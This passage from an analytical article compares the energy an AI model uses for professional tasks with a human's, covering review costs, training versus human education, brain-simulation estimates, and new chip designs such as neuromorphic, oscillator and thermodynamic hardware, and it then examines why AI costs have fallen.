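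OpenAI has not published the energy its models used. GPT-5's average task took about 4.5 minutes and cost $0.76, to judge by the paper's speed and cost ratios. For current models, prices give an upper limit on the number of output tokens. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* lists a cost of $2.89 for GPT-6.2 Astra to do a task in Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. At $40 per million output tokens, that pays for at most 72,000 tokens. The energy then depends on how the model runs:

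| | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| 72,000 tokens at 0.92 joules, as on the busy server | 18 |
| The same, with 4.8 times the energy for long texts | 88 |
| 72,000 tokens at 7.2 joules, the upper estimate for large models | 144 |
| One coding task on an unshared server, measured | 830 |

The factor of 4.8 is an estimate from *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* of how much more energy an agent's request needs than an ordinary one, even with prefix caching. Applying it to a busy server is a rough adjustment. The last row is a direct measurement from *Where Does the Energy Go?*, but the software tasks measured may take a person more or less than 404 minutes.

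A model uses 18 to 144 watt-hours per attempt, compared with a brain's 135, but some of its attempts fail and a person has to check them all. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) accounts for failures by dividing the energy of all attempts by the number of verified completions. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's in 39% of comparisons. If we count only those as successes, 18 watt-hours per attempt becomes 47 per success.

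Review adds much more. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work for the first time, which uses 36 watt-hours of brain energy. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the time and money saved when a professional asks the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the model's work isn't good enough. The same formula works for energy:

total = model + review + (1 − *w*) × full human task,

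where *w* is the share of attempts that the professional accepts. The following table gives the results in watt-hours.

| | Brain only | Whole body |
|---|---|---|
| Professional working alone | 135 | 673 |
| Review and redoing, *w* = 39% | 118 | 592 |
| Most the model can use before it loses | 16 | 81 |
| Review and redoing, *w* = 82% | 60 | 301 |
| Most the model can use before it loses | 75 | 372 |

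The 39% success rate is based on a strict standard, because it counts a usable report as a failure if a professional's is better. Other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, most often as acceptable but inferior. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If professionals redid only that share of the losing work, they would accept about 82% of all attempts.

If the strict standard is used and only the brain's energy is counted, even the lowest estimate, 18 watt-hours, is slightly too high for the model to save energy. If the looser standard is used and the whole body's energy is counted, all three estimates for a shared server are low enough. Including office equipment also makes the comparison more favourable to the model, because a computer that draws 50 watts would add 337 watt-hours to the professional's unaided work, more than twice what the brain uses.

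Review takes 27% as long as the full task, so a model that succeeds less than 27% of the time cannot save human energy in this set-up, however little electricity it uses. This matters for work harder than GDPval. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed only 12% of the tasks in GDPx, a test that the research company SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. One GDPx exercise requires the model to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, whereas GDPval supplies everything in the prompt. If review took the same share of time as on GDPval, checking 100 attempts would take as much human energy as doing 27 tasks and would save the energy of doing only 12.

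GDPval has other limits. GPT-5 did worse when researchers shortened the prompts and left out context. The calculation also favours the human because it leaves out the time needed to check a professional's work and the possibility that the work is unusable.

A task can also take less energy if the model writes fewer tokens, even if the energy per token stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a newer version of GDPval while writing 22% fewer output tokens. More reasoning can increase the energy per task. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* found that accuracy per joule was highest with a medium amount of reasoning and up to 3.14 times lower at the extremes. Beyond the optimum, energy rose faster than accuracy.

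### Energy per education

A model needs training before it can do any of this work, and a professional needs an upbringing. The energy a body uses in 20 years at 100 watts is

20 years × 8,766 hours × 100 watts ≈ 17.5 megawatt-hours.

Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body because all of it may help gather the information a person learns from. The brain alone would use about 3.5 megawatt-hours.

| Training run | Gigawatt-hours | Equivalent in 20-year upbringings |
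|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | over 50 | over 2,850 |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs on H100 chips | 98 | 5,600 |

The GPT-4 figure is an estimate from *Exploring subthreshold processing for next-generation TinyAI*. By this measure, human learning is far more efficient, and a person also learns to walk, handle objects and deal with other people. But a developer can copy a trained model to any number of servers, while each new professional needs a separate education.

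If 100 million people used the model in the last row, each person's share of the training energy would be about 1 kilowatt-hour, as much as a body uses in 10 hours. If each of them sent ten short requests a day for a year, training would add 0.27 watt-hours to each request, nearly as much as the 0.34 watt-hours OpenAI gives for answering one. Training's share of the energy is smaller for longer tasks. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* cites an estimate that running a model can take up to 90% of its lifetime energy, in which case training adds about 11% to the energy used to run it.

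The energy used to educate a professional has to be spread over a single career. Assuming 40 years of 1,800 working hours each, education adds about 240 watt-hours to every hour of work, or 1,640 watt-hours to a 404-minute task, which is more than twice what the body uses during the task. Counting both the person's education and the model's training therefore favours a widely used model, though developers also use energy on failed experiments and replace their models much more often than people retire.

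Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at an event hosted by *The Indian Express*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* that he said training a person takes about 20 years of life and food, on top of the evolution of the 100 billion people who came before. Altman thought it fairer to compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses, and said that AI had "probably" caught up by that measure.

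The figures support him for some questions. An answer that takes 0.34 watt-hours uses as much energy as a brain does in one minute, or a whole body in 12 seconds. The model is more efficient only if a person would have to think for longer than that. For a reasoning answer, which takes 4.7 watt-hours by Bahi's central estimate, the model breaks even with a brain at 14 minutes of thinking.

Technology executives and sustainability advocates criticised the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, did not want technology equated with human beings. His objection is moral, but it also points to a practical weakness in the comparison, because people eat whether or not a chatbot answers questions for them.

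Counting the energy used during evolution does little to support Altman's case. If those 100 billion people lived for 30 years on average and used 100 watts each, they used as much energy as today's data centres would in about 5,400 years. But language models learned from text that people wrote, so they depend on the same history, and a consistent comparison would add that energy to both sides.

### Where to draw the boundary

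*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that efficiency comparisons mean something only if they state what they include. For the human side of a 404-minute task, the choice of boundary can change the result more than 2,000-fold:

| What counts | Watts | Watt-hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| Extra brain power for concentrating | 1 | 7 |
| Brain | 20 | 135 |
| Body | 100 | 673 |
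| Average person's share of world energy use | 2,500 | 16,600 |

The last row is Sharma's figure for humanity's total energy use divided by 8.1 billion people. It includes the energy used for a person's food, home and transport, as well as a share of the energy used by all industry, including data centres. Much of this energy is fuel, and power stations often lose more than half of a fuel's energy, so a strict comparison would also count the fuel burned to power the model, raising its figure two- or threefold.

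The choice of boundary matters less for the machine. If the busy server uses 18 watt-hours for a task, its GPUs use about 11 of them. Including average cooling and power losses in the building would raise the total to about 29. Idle machines, experiments and chip manufacturing would add more.

The right boundary for the comparison depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to know how efficient computing hardware can become should compare brains with chips. A company deciding whether its staff or an AI model should do a task can ignore the energy used to train them, because both are already trained.

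Forecasts of energy demand depend on how much energy AI adds to existing use. Hard thinking barely raises the brain's power use, as *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) also notes. A professional who hands a task to a model therefore saves at most about 7 watt-hours of brain energy, which is less than any of the estimates for the model. The rest of the person's energy use continues, and the data centre's electricity adds to it. AI can therefore be more efficient than a person per task and still raise total energy use.

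### The energy needed to simulate a brain

Some of the most extreme comparisons come from brain simulations. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) extrapolates from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. The project's supercomputer used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons. At that rate, a whole mouse brain, with ten times as many neurons, would take 2.7 megawatts, and a human brain, with a thousand times as many as the mouse, would take 2.7 gigawatts.

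The original simulation took more than 8 hours to reproduce one second of activity, about 30,000 times slower than real time. Correcting for speed would raise the human figure from 2.7 gigawatts to about 81 terawatts, roughly four times humanity's total energy use. Stiefel and Coggan reach an even higher figure because they put the slowed simulation at 900 million times a brain's power, although 2.7 gigawatts is 225 million times the 12 watts they give for a brain.

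The result depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes. *AHaH Computing* starts from an IBM simulation of a billion neurons, which has far fewer changing variables than real tissue, and estimates that a human-scale cortex would need over 7 gigawatts at full speed. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the 81-terawatt estimate. A measure of the energy needed for intelligence shouldn't change this much just because one simulation tracks more of the brain's chemistry.

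They measure how hard it is for a chip to copy the physical processes in a brain. Testing a brain on a chip's task would be just as misleading. A person who takes 10 seconds to multiply two numbers uses 200 joules of brain energy, while a B200 uses about half a trillionth of a joule. By that test, the chip is about 400 trillion times as efficient as the brain.

Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure. They argue that it would still have to do as much computation as the brain, and that an approach without precise biological detail might save a factor of 1,000 at most. They also don't count success in limited areas, such as writing text, as evidence of human-level intelligence. But they assume that equal computation is necessary without demonstrating it. Pocket calculators outperform people at arithmetic without anything like a brain's complexity, and GPT-5,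 running on ordinary AI servers, took a few minutes to produce work that experts often preferred to a professional's.

Their argument is stronger for abilities that language models lack. Tests of office work don't measure how much energy a machine would need to learn continuously from experience, or to control a body as well as a person does. Stiefel and Coggan give the example of building a footpath, which combines planning with the skilled use of several tools. An energy estimate for such work would have to come from measurements of robots that can do it, not from a brain simulation.

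## Can new kinds of chip cut AI's energy use a thousandfold?

A new architecture can reduce how much arithmetic a GPU does and how much data it moves, but not how much energy each operation takes. Several start-ups and research groups are therefore developing new kinds of chip, and some aim to cut AI's energy use by a factor of 1,000 or more. Physics allows savings this large, but so far researchers have only simulated or calculated them for complete AI tasks. On working hardware, they have measured savings of roughly 2-fold to 70-fold, and the largest of these depend heavily on what the hardware is compared with.

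### The physical floor

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 16-bit operation on NVIDIA's B200 takes about 0.5 picojoules, which is 170 million times as much.

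That ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because one operation involves many bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about a thousand logic gates. If each gate erased one bit, the chip would still use about 170,000 times the minimum energy.

Part of this gap exists because chips must be reliable. Heat makes electrons move at random, and this thermal noise could flip a bit. Berkeley Lab, a US government research centre, explains that even a chip's smallest devices therefore work at energies thousands of times greater than the noise. Sending signals along wires accounts for much of the rest.

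The brain also uses far more energy than the limit, by Levy and Calvert's estimate, but the limit applies only to erasing information. Reversible logic gates keep enough information to run backwards, which lets a circuit recover some of its energy. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes a proof of concept, Vaire Computing's Ice River test chip, which is not an AI processor. It combines reversible gates with a power supply that works like a pendulum.

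### Pulses instead of continuous numbers

Neuromorphic chips copy some of the brain's energy-saving features. In a spiking network, each artificial neuron adds up incoming pulses and sends its own only when the total passes a threshold. Silent neurons require almost no arithmetic or data movement. Each group of neurons also has its connection strengths stored in memory beside it.

Intel's Loihi 2 is one of the best-known neuromorphic chips. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to the chip. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformer models on a small GPU for portable devices and used half the energy. Nazeer, Schöne and colleagues (2023) used SpiNNaker2, a chip with 152 small processor cores, to run a language model that matched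 an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. They found large energy savings when the chip handled one request at a time.

GPUs are least efficient when they handle one request at a time, so a busy data centre would save less energy by switching chips. Memory is another obstacle. A Loihi 2 chip holds up to 120 million synapses, so storing the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 would take more than 23,000 chips.

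SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, adapts much larger language models to work with pulses. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted an existing transformer into a model with 7 billion parameters and also built one with 76 billion. Their method turns the numbers passing between layers into pulse counts, and about 69% of the signals are zero. They estimate that, on hardware that can skip the zeros, an operation would use about 43 times less energy than a 16-bit multiplication and addition, and about 7 times less than an 8-bit one.

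The models ran on ordinary GPUs, which can't easily skip zeros in irregular positions. SpikingBrain also produced its first token more than 100 times as fast as a standard transformer on a prompt of 4 million tokens, but that gain came mainly from its linear and sliding-window attention, not from the pulses.

### Computing inside the memory

Fetching a parameter from external memory can take far more energy than calculating with it. In-memory computing avoids this transfer by doing the arithmetic where the parameters are stored, or right beside them.

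IBM's NorthPole does this with digital circuits. In 2024 IBM reported that 16 NorthPole cards running a language model with 3 billion parameters produced 28,356 tokens per second at 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token. They generated 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as the fastest-responding GPU in the comparison. IBM measured this on real chips, but a GPU set up for the quickest response runs small batches and wastes much of its energy. The 672 watts also exclude the rest of the server.

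Each NorthPole chip has only about 200 megabytes of memory, so K3 would need around 7,000 of them even at 4 bits per parameter. The type of memory closest to the arithmetic circuits takes up a lot of space, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that its cells have hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips.

Analog chips use the physics of their circuits to multiply. The chip stores each parameter as the conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from all the cells on a wire add up to the complete sum of products. Converters must turn digital inputs into voltages and the summed currents back into digital numbers. This takes energy and space, and more precise converters need more of both.

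*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two in-memory test chips. One did 29.9 trillion operations per joule with 4-bit inputs and 5-bit parameters, and the other did 37.5 trillion with 2-bit inputs. The first chip therefore used 0.033 picojoules per operation, less than a fourfold saving on the 0.12 or so used by a B200 running 4-bit numbers at peak speed. The test chips were made with a much older manufacturing process, so a modern version could do better, but the comparison also favours them because the B200's figure covers a complete processor with its memory.

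Analog cells are also slightly inaccurate. *ASSERT* (2026) examines this problem in diffusion models, which improve an image over many steps. The errors persist from one step to the next, so they can affect the whole process. *ASSERT* adjusts the amount of randomness at each step to limit the effect of these errors.

*Voltage-controlled magnetoelectric devices for neuromorphic diffusion process* reports an image-generation experiment with magnetic memory devices. The devices were about 1,000 times better than traditional hardware in energy per bit per area. That measure includes chip area as well as energy and covers only the devices, so the result doesn't mean that a complete computer would use a thousandth of the electricity.

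### Coupled oscillators

An oscillator is a circuit whose voltage rises and falls in a regular cycle, and its phase is its current position in that cycle. Connected oscillators influence one another's timing. The Kuramoto model describes this with one equation per oscillator:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Here θ is the phase, ω the oscillator's natural speed and K the strength of each connection. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) notes that researchers also model fireflies, power grids and neurons this way. Two oscillators with the same natural speed synchronise if K is positive and settle at opposite phases if it is negative. If their speeds differ, they lock together only when the difference is no more than 2K. Training can set the connections among thousands of oscillators so that random phases develop into a useful pattern.

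The start-up Unconventional AI used this principle for Un-0, a series of image generators it released in June 2026. The company had raised $475 million the previous December, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*. Un-0 makes an image in three steps:

1. The main group of oscillators starts at random phases.
2. A smaller group, set to represent a category such as shoes or trains, pulls the main group towards a matching pattern.
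3. A decoder, a small neural network, turns the final phases into pixels.

Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* reports the results as FID scores, which measure how far generated images differ from real ones; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures, the score improved from 11.01 with 1,024 oscillators to 8.76 with 4,096. On 64 × 64-pixel pictures, the largest model, with 16,384 oscillators, scored 6.74. The Next Web compares Un-0's results to Stable Diffusion's, but the company says only that they overlap with the results several established methods achieved when first introduced.

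The thousandfold saving is a five-year target that Krishnamoorthy set in slides for the company. Un-0 runs as a simulation on conventional hardware, so nobody has measured how much energy an oscillator version would use.

Wang (2026), in *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics*, gives a more specific estimate. The study's co-author, Sara Achour, is also a co-founder of Unconventional AI. It starts from the measured power of a real chip with 1,440 oscillators and extrapolates to a larger one that would draw handwritten digits. With 24 connections per oscillator and 4-bit connection strengths, each image would take 23 microjoules, compared with an estimated 7 to 79 millijoules for digital generators. The advantage shrinks quickly if the model needs more connections or more precision:

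| Connections per oscillator | Bits per connection | Energy per image | Saving over digital generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 23 microjoules | 300- to 3,400-fold |
| 24 | 8 | 0.36 millijoules | 19- to 220-fold |
| 3,135 (all to all) | 4 | 2.5 millijoules | 3- to 32-fold |

Wiring also takes up space. Wang compares two chips of 1.44 square millimetres made with the same process. One had room for 560 oscillators linked only to their neighbours, and the other had room for 30 that were all linked to one another. With connections packed as densely as on the second chip, linking 4,096 oscillators to one another would take about 28,000 square millimetres, more than 30 times the area of the largest ordinary chips. A newer process or a different circuit would reduce the area, but the number of connections would still grow with the square of the number of oscillators.

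Large physical arrays exist, and Ferreira (2026) describes one in *Scientists synchronize 105,000 nano-oscillators in just 45 nanoseconds*. But an image generator also needs separately adjustable connections, which are harder to achieve than synchronisation.

### Thermodynamic computing

Ordinary chips use energy to suppress thermal noise, while thermodynamic computers use the noise as part of the calculation. This suits tasks that need random numbers anyway, such as generating images by diffusion.

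The most prominent design comes from the start-up Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, describe a grid of circuits that each produce a random bit, +1 or −1. The bit's neighbours shift its odds:

probability of +1 = σ(2β(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ + hᵢ)).

J is the learned strength of each connection, *h* is the bit's own bias, β is a scaling factor, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The grid updates its bits repeatedly until likely patterns appear more often than unlikely ones.

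Earlier machines used one grid to represent all possible images. A grid trained on both aeroplanes and dogs can get stuck producing only one of them, because the patterns in between are very improbable. The Extropic design avoids this with a chain of up to eight grids, each removing only some of the noise from an image.

The task was to generate small black-and-white pictures of clothing. The estimated energy per image is the number of grids × updates × bits per grid × energy per update. With 8 grids, 250 updates, 4,900 bits and 2 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), this comes to about 20 billionths of a joule. Jelinčič and colleagues calculate that GPU-based generators need about 10,000 times as much for images of similar quality. The GPU figure is also calculated, from the manufacturer's specifications, and is probably too low, so in that respect the comparison understates the difference.

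*npj Unconventional Computing* has since published the design, but the researchers built and measured only the random-bit circuit. They simulated the rest on GPUs and estimated its energy use from physical models. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* states this limitation clearly, but *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) wrongly says that Extropic's hardware has already achieved the 10,000-fold gain.

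Scaling up is difficult too. Adding bits without adding connections can make the images worse, and larger grids need more updates. When Wang trained Extropic's type of model on greyscale clothing pictures, it had an FID of 112.8 (lower is better), compared with 80.8 for the oscillator model. Wang's study proposes the oscillator model, but it gave both models a similar number of parameters.

*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates an even larger saving, of more than 10 million times, for a simulated device that imitates a neural network. Measured savings on related hardware are much smaller. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a machine built from reprogrammable chips that solves optimisation problems with random bits. With a million bits, it used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU. A smaller machine used over 50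 times less than a GPU on a problem one twentieth the size. Purpose-built chips should do better than reprogrammable ones, so larger savings may be possible.

Normal Computing has a working thermodynamic chip, CN101. In *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (2026), Coles, who works at Normal, reports that one chip generated handwritten digits and six chips together generated CIFAR-10 images. The six chips needed 62 times fewer cycles when they ran all the model's layers at once instead of one after another, but Coles gives no energy figure. The company is aiming for a thousandfold gain, but ARIA, the British agency that funds the project, says in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) that it is unclear how far the approach can scale.

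### From the core operation to the whole system

Most of the largest claimed savings cover only the part of the work that the new hardware does best. Sun and colleagues are unusually clear about how much energy the rest uses. They designed an image generator whose core is a network of 4,096 nodes that settle into a low-energy state, and projected its energy use from simulations of a 64-node circuit. The core would use 0.11 microjoules per image. Adding the decoder, on an efficient in-memory chip, would raise the total to 5.9 microjoules, of which the core is only 2%. With the decoder on a GPU, the total would rise to millijoules.

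The core is still useful. Without it, the average FID on CIFAR-10 worsened from 6.5 to 18.2. But making the core even more efficient would save almost no energy, because the conventional neural network beside it uses nearly all of it.

Extropic's design has the same problem with colour images. Jelinčič and colleagues added a neural network to translate CIFAR-10 images into bits and back. That network was about a tenth the size of a conventional generator's, so the hybrid would use about a tenth of the energy. Needing some ordinary computing reduced the energy saving from 10,000-fold to about 10-fold.

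A general formula explains these results. If the new hardware takes over a share *f* of a system's energy use and does that work *s* times as efficiently, then

total saving = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

With *s* = 1,000, the total saving is 10-fold if *f* is 90% and 91-fold if it is 99%. For a chatbot, *f* may be much lower. In Google's measurement of Gemini prompts, AI chips used 58% of the electricity. Making them 1,000 times as efficient would cut the total only 2.4-fold if everything else stayed the same. The real saving would be somewhat larger because the chips would give off less heat and need less cooling, but the servers' ordinary processors and memory would still need power.

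A chip that improves only arithmetic would save less still. For the 70-billion-parameter model in a batch of 100 users, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save only 28% of the energy for arithmetic and fetching parameters combined. Communication between chips also limits the savings. In Oregon State University's *New chip uses AI to shrink large language models' energy footprint* (2025), a researcher says that the energy needed to send a bit is falling more slowly than demand for faster data transfer is rising. The new hardware will also need conventional parts. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a job advert from Unconventional AI shows that its planned chip includes an ordinary processor.

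### Flourish

The start-up Flourish is looking to the brain for a new design. It raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Jeff Bezos among the investors, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). It plans to map real neurons and their connections, work out what its founders call the brain's core algorithm, and reproduce it in silicon. Its planned system, Cortex AI, is meant to run on 20 to 50 watts.

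Flourish has not shown a working system, and a laptop can already run a small language model on a similar amount of power. The brain may not have a single core algorithm to find. Even if it does, running that algorithm on an ordinary chip would lose the advantage of synapses, which store their own connection strengths.

### Do the chip and the model have to change together?

SpikingBrain's pulses save little energy on a GPU, which is one reason to change the model and the chip together. The other is that conventional models don't fit the new chips well. In Wang's experiments, a standard training method for image generators required the model to follow straight paths from noise to image, which the oscillators couldn't do. They did much better when training scored only the final image, whatever path they took to reach it. Sun and colleagues add that conversion, noise and limited precision can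 reduce the gain from moving single operations of an existing network onto special hardware.

Krishnamoorthy points out in slides that researchers use matrix multiplication because current chips do it well, and chip makers optimise it because researchers use it. Neither group therefore has much reason to change first. Faiyaz Elahi Mullick, who works on brain-inspired computing, also says in University of Virginia's *Could the Human Brain Hold the Key to Energy-Efficient AI?* that the field needs both new software and new hardware. Coles disagrees about the software. Customers won't want to retrain their models for a new chip, so Normal designs its hardware for models that people already use. That makes adoption easier but gives up some of the freedom that the oscillator designs rely on.

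Skeptics argue that ordinary accelerators will improve faster than their rivals mature. Between the H100 of 2022 and the Rubin chip of 2026, the energy per operation at peak speed fell 6- to 12-fold, partly because of the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. At that pace, a new chip 1,000 times as efficient as today's GPUs that took five years to arrive would be only 50 to 100 times as efficient as its competitors. A chip 10 times as efficient as today's would have no advantage left. In *Investing in Unconventional*, even a16z, a venture capital firm that backed the company, accepts that only a very large improvement would make room for a new design beside NVIDIA's. Olin-Ammentorp recommends that researchers in brain-inspired computing leave more efficient arithmetic to the established chip makers and concentrate on dense memory, continuous learning and avoiding conversions between analog and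 digital signals.

But GPUs may not keep up this pace. Shortening numbers from 16 to 4 bits accounts for about a fourfold gain, which leaves only 1.6- to 3-fold for everything else. Numbers can be halved in length at most twice more. If ordinary chips improve more slowly, a rival with even a tenfold saving across a whole server would have much longer to reach the market.

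## How much of AI's falling cost has come from new architectures?

Most of the recent fall in AI's cost probably comes from better data, training methods, hardware and serving. But the largest gain of the past decade may have come from a change of architecture, when transformers replaced recurrent networks. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Alternatives to the transformer have to compete with this falling price, as do new chips. At that pace, a tenfold saving from a new architecture equals about 11 months of ordinary progress.

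### Measuring the decline

Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks, two covering mathematics, one science and two game-like puzzles. For each date, they found the cheapest model that reached a given score, counting all the tokens it used. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the science test. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. Random guessing counts as zero on this scale, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains, so a score of 75% means that the model answered 81.25% of the questions correctly.

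Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics tests and 7- to 10-fold on the puzzles. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 66% per quarter, and slowed to 32% per quarter two years later. This may be because the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, in which case part of the early drop would come from lower profit margins rather than cheaper computing. The 13-fold figure also assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model, and some models do well on a benchmark because their developers trained them for it.

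Other methods give very different rates. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, an earlier study based on prices per token, found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. It puts models' benchmark results on a single scale, compares them with the compute used in training, and attributes any improvement that extra compute cannot explain to better software.

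Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. The usual model is

capability = *A* × training compute,

where *A* is whatever number makes the equation fit. It therefore includes better data and training methods as well as new architectures, along with any errors in the compute figures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates from 1.1- to 300-fold a year and gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

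The sixfold saving in training compute makes each answer only about 2.4 times cheaper if developers scale parameters and training data equally, as standard advice recommends. This is because a training budget six times smaller means a model with √6, or about 2.4, times fewer parameters, and the cost of generating each token falls by the same factor. The remaining factor of about 5 would have to come from elsewhere, such as cheaper chips, better serving or lower margins. Developers can also train a small model on far more data than the standard advice recommends, which makes training more expensive but every answer cheaper.

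### Where the savings come from

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. But much of this algorithmic progress did not require a new architecture.

**Reinforcement learning**, which trains a model by rewarding its successful answers, is the clearest example. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. They had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index used by Anthropic. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate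 that the switch to reasoning models improved performance as much as using up to ten times the pretraining compute would, although it also made answers more expensive.

Pretraining has since started to improve again. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has fallen since GPT-5.3, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz.

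**Better data** may have improved pretraining more than better models have. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the optimiser and training settings as well as the architecture. With up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs per model, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

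This result may not hold for large models. Small models gain more from carefully filtered data because their capacity is limited. Patel and Han also think better recipes helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure.

**Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, but customers who use only the small one still benefit from its lower running cost.

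Chips and number formats may account for about a fifth of the decline in price. Energy per operation falls 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year between NVIDIA's H100 and Rubin chips. If the cost of an operation fell equally fast, this would explain 17% to 24% of a 13-fold annual decline in price, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Better serving software, including larger batches and prefix caching, adds to the saving.

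New architectures have lowered costs through mixture of experts and sparse attention. Mixture of experts has reduced training compute by up to a factor of two, according to Gundlach and colleagues, and sparse attention helped DeepSeek roughly halve its prices. At the overall trend of 13-fold a year, a twofold saving takes about three months. Roodman and Bye's measure probably misses some of the benefit of efficient attention, because most of their benchmarks have short prompts.

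### Recurrent networks against transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tested architecture's contribution more directly. They began with ablations, which reverse one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most changes gave small gains:

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain in compute efficiency |
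|---|---|---|
| Rescaling vectors before each block | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |

Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. When the researchers simultaneously reversed four of the changes made since 2017, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the results of the separate ablations gave 3.55 times. An old component may work worse in a modern design than in its original one.

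The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older recurrent networks, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. They fitted the results with a scaling law,

L = E + A·C⁻ᵅ,

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the transformer with older components and 0.067 for the LSTM.

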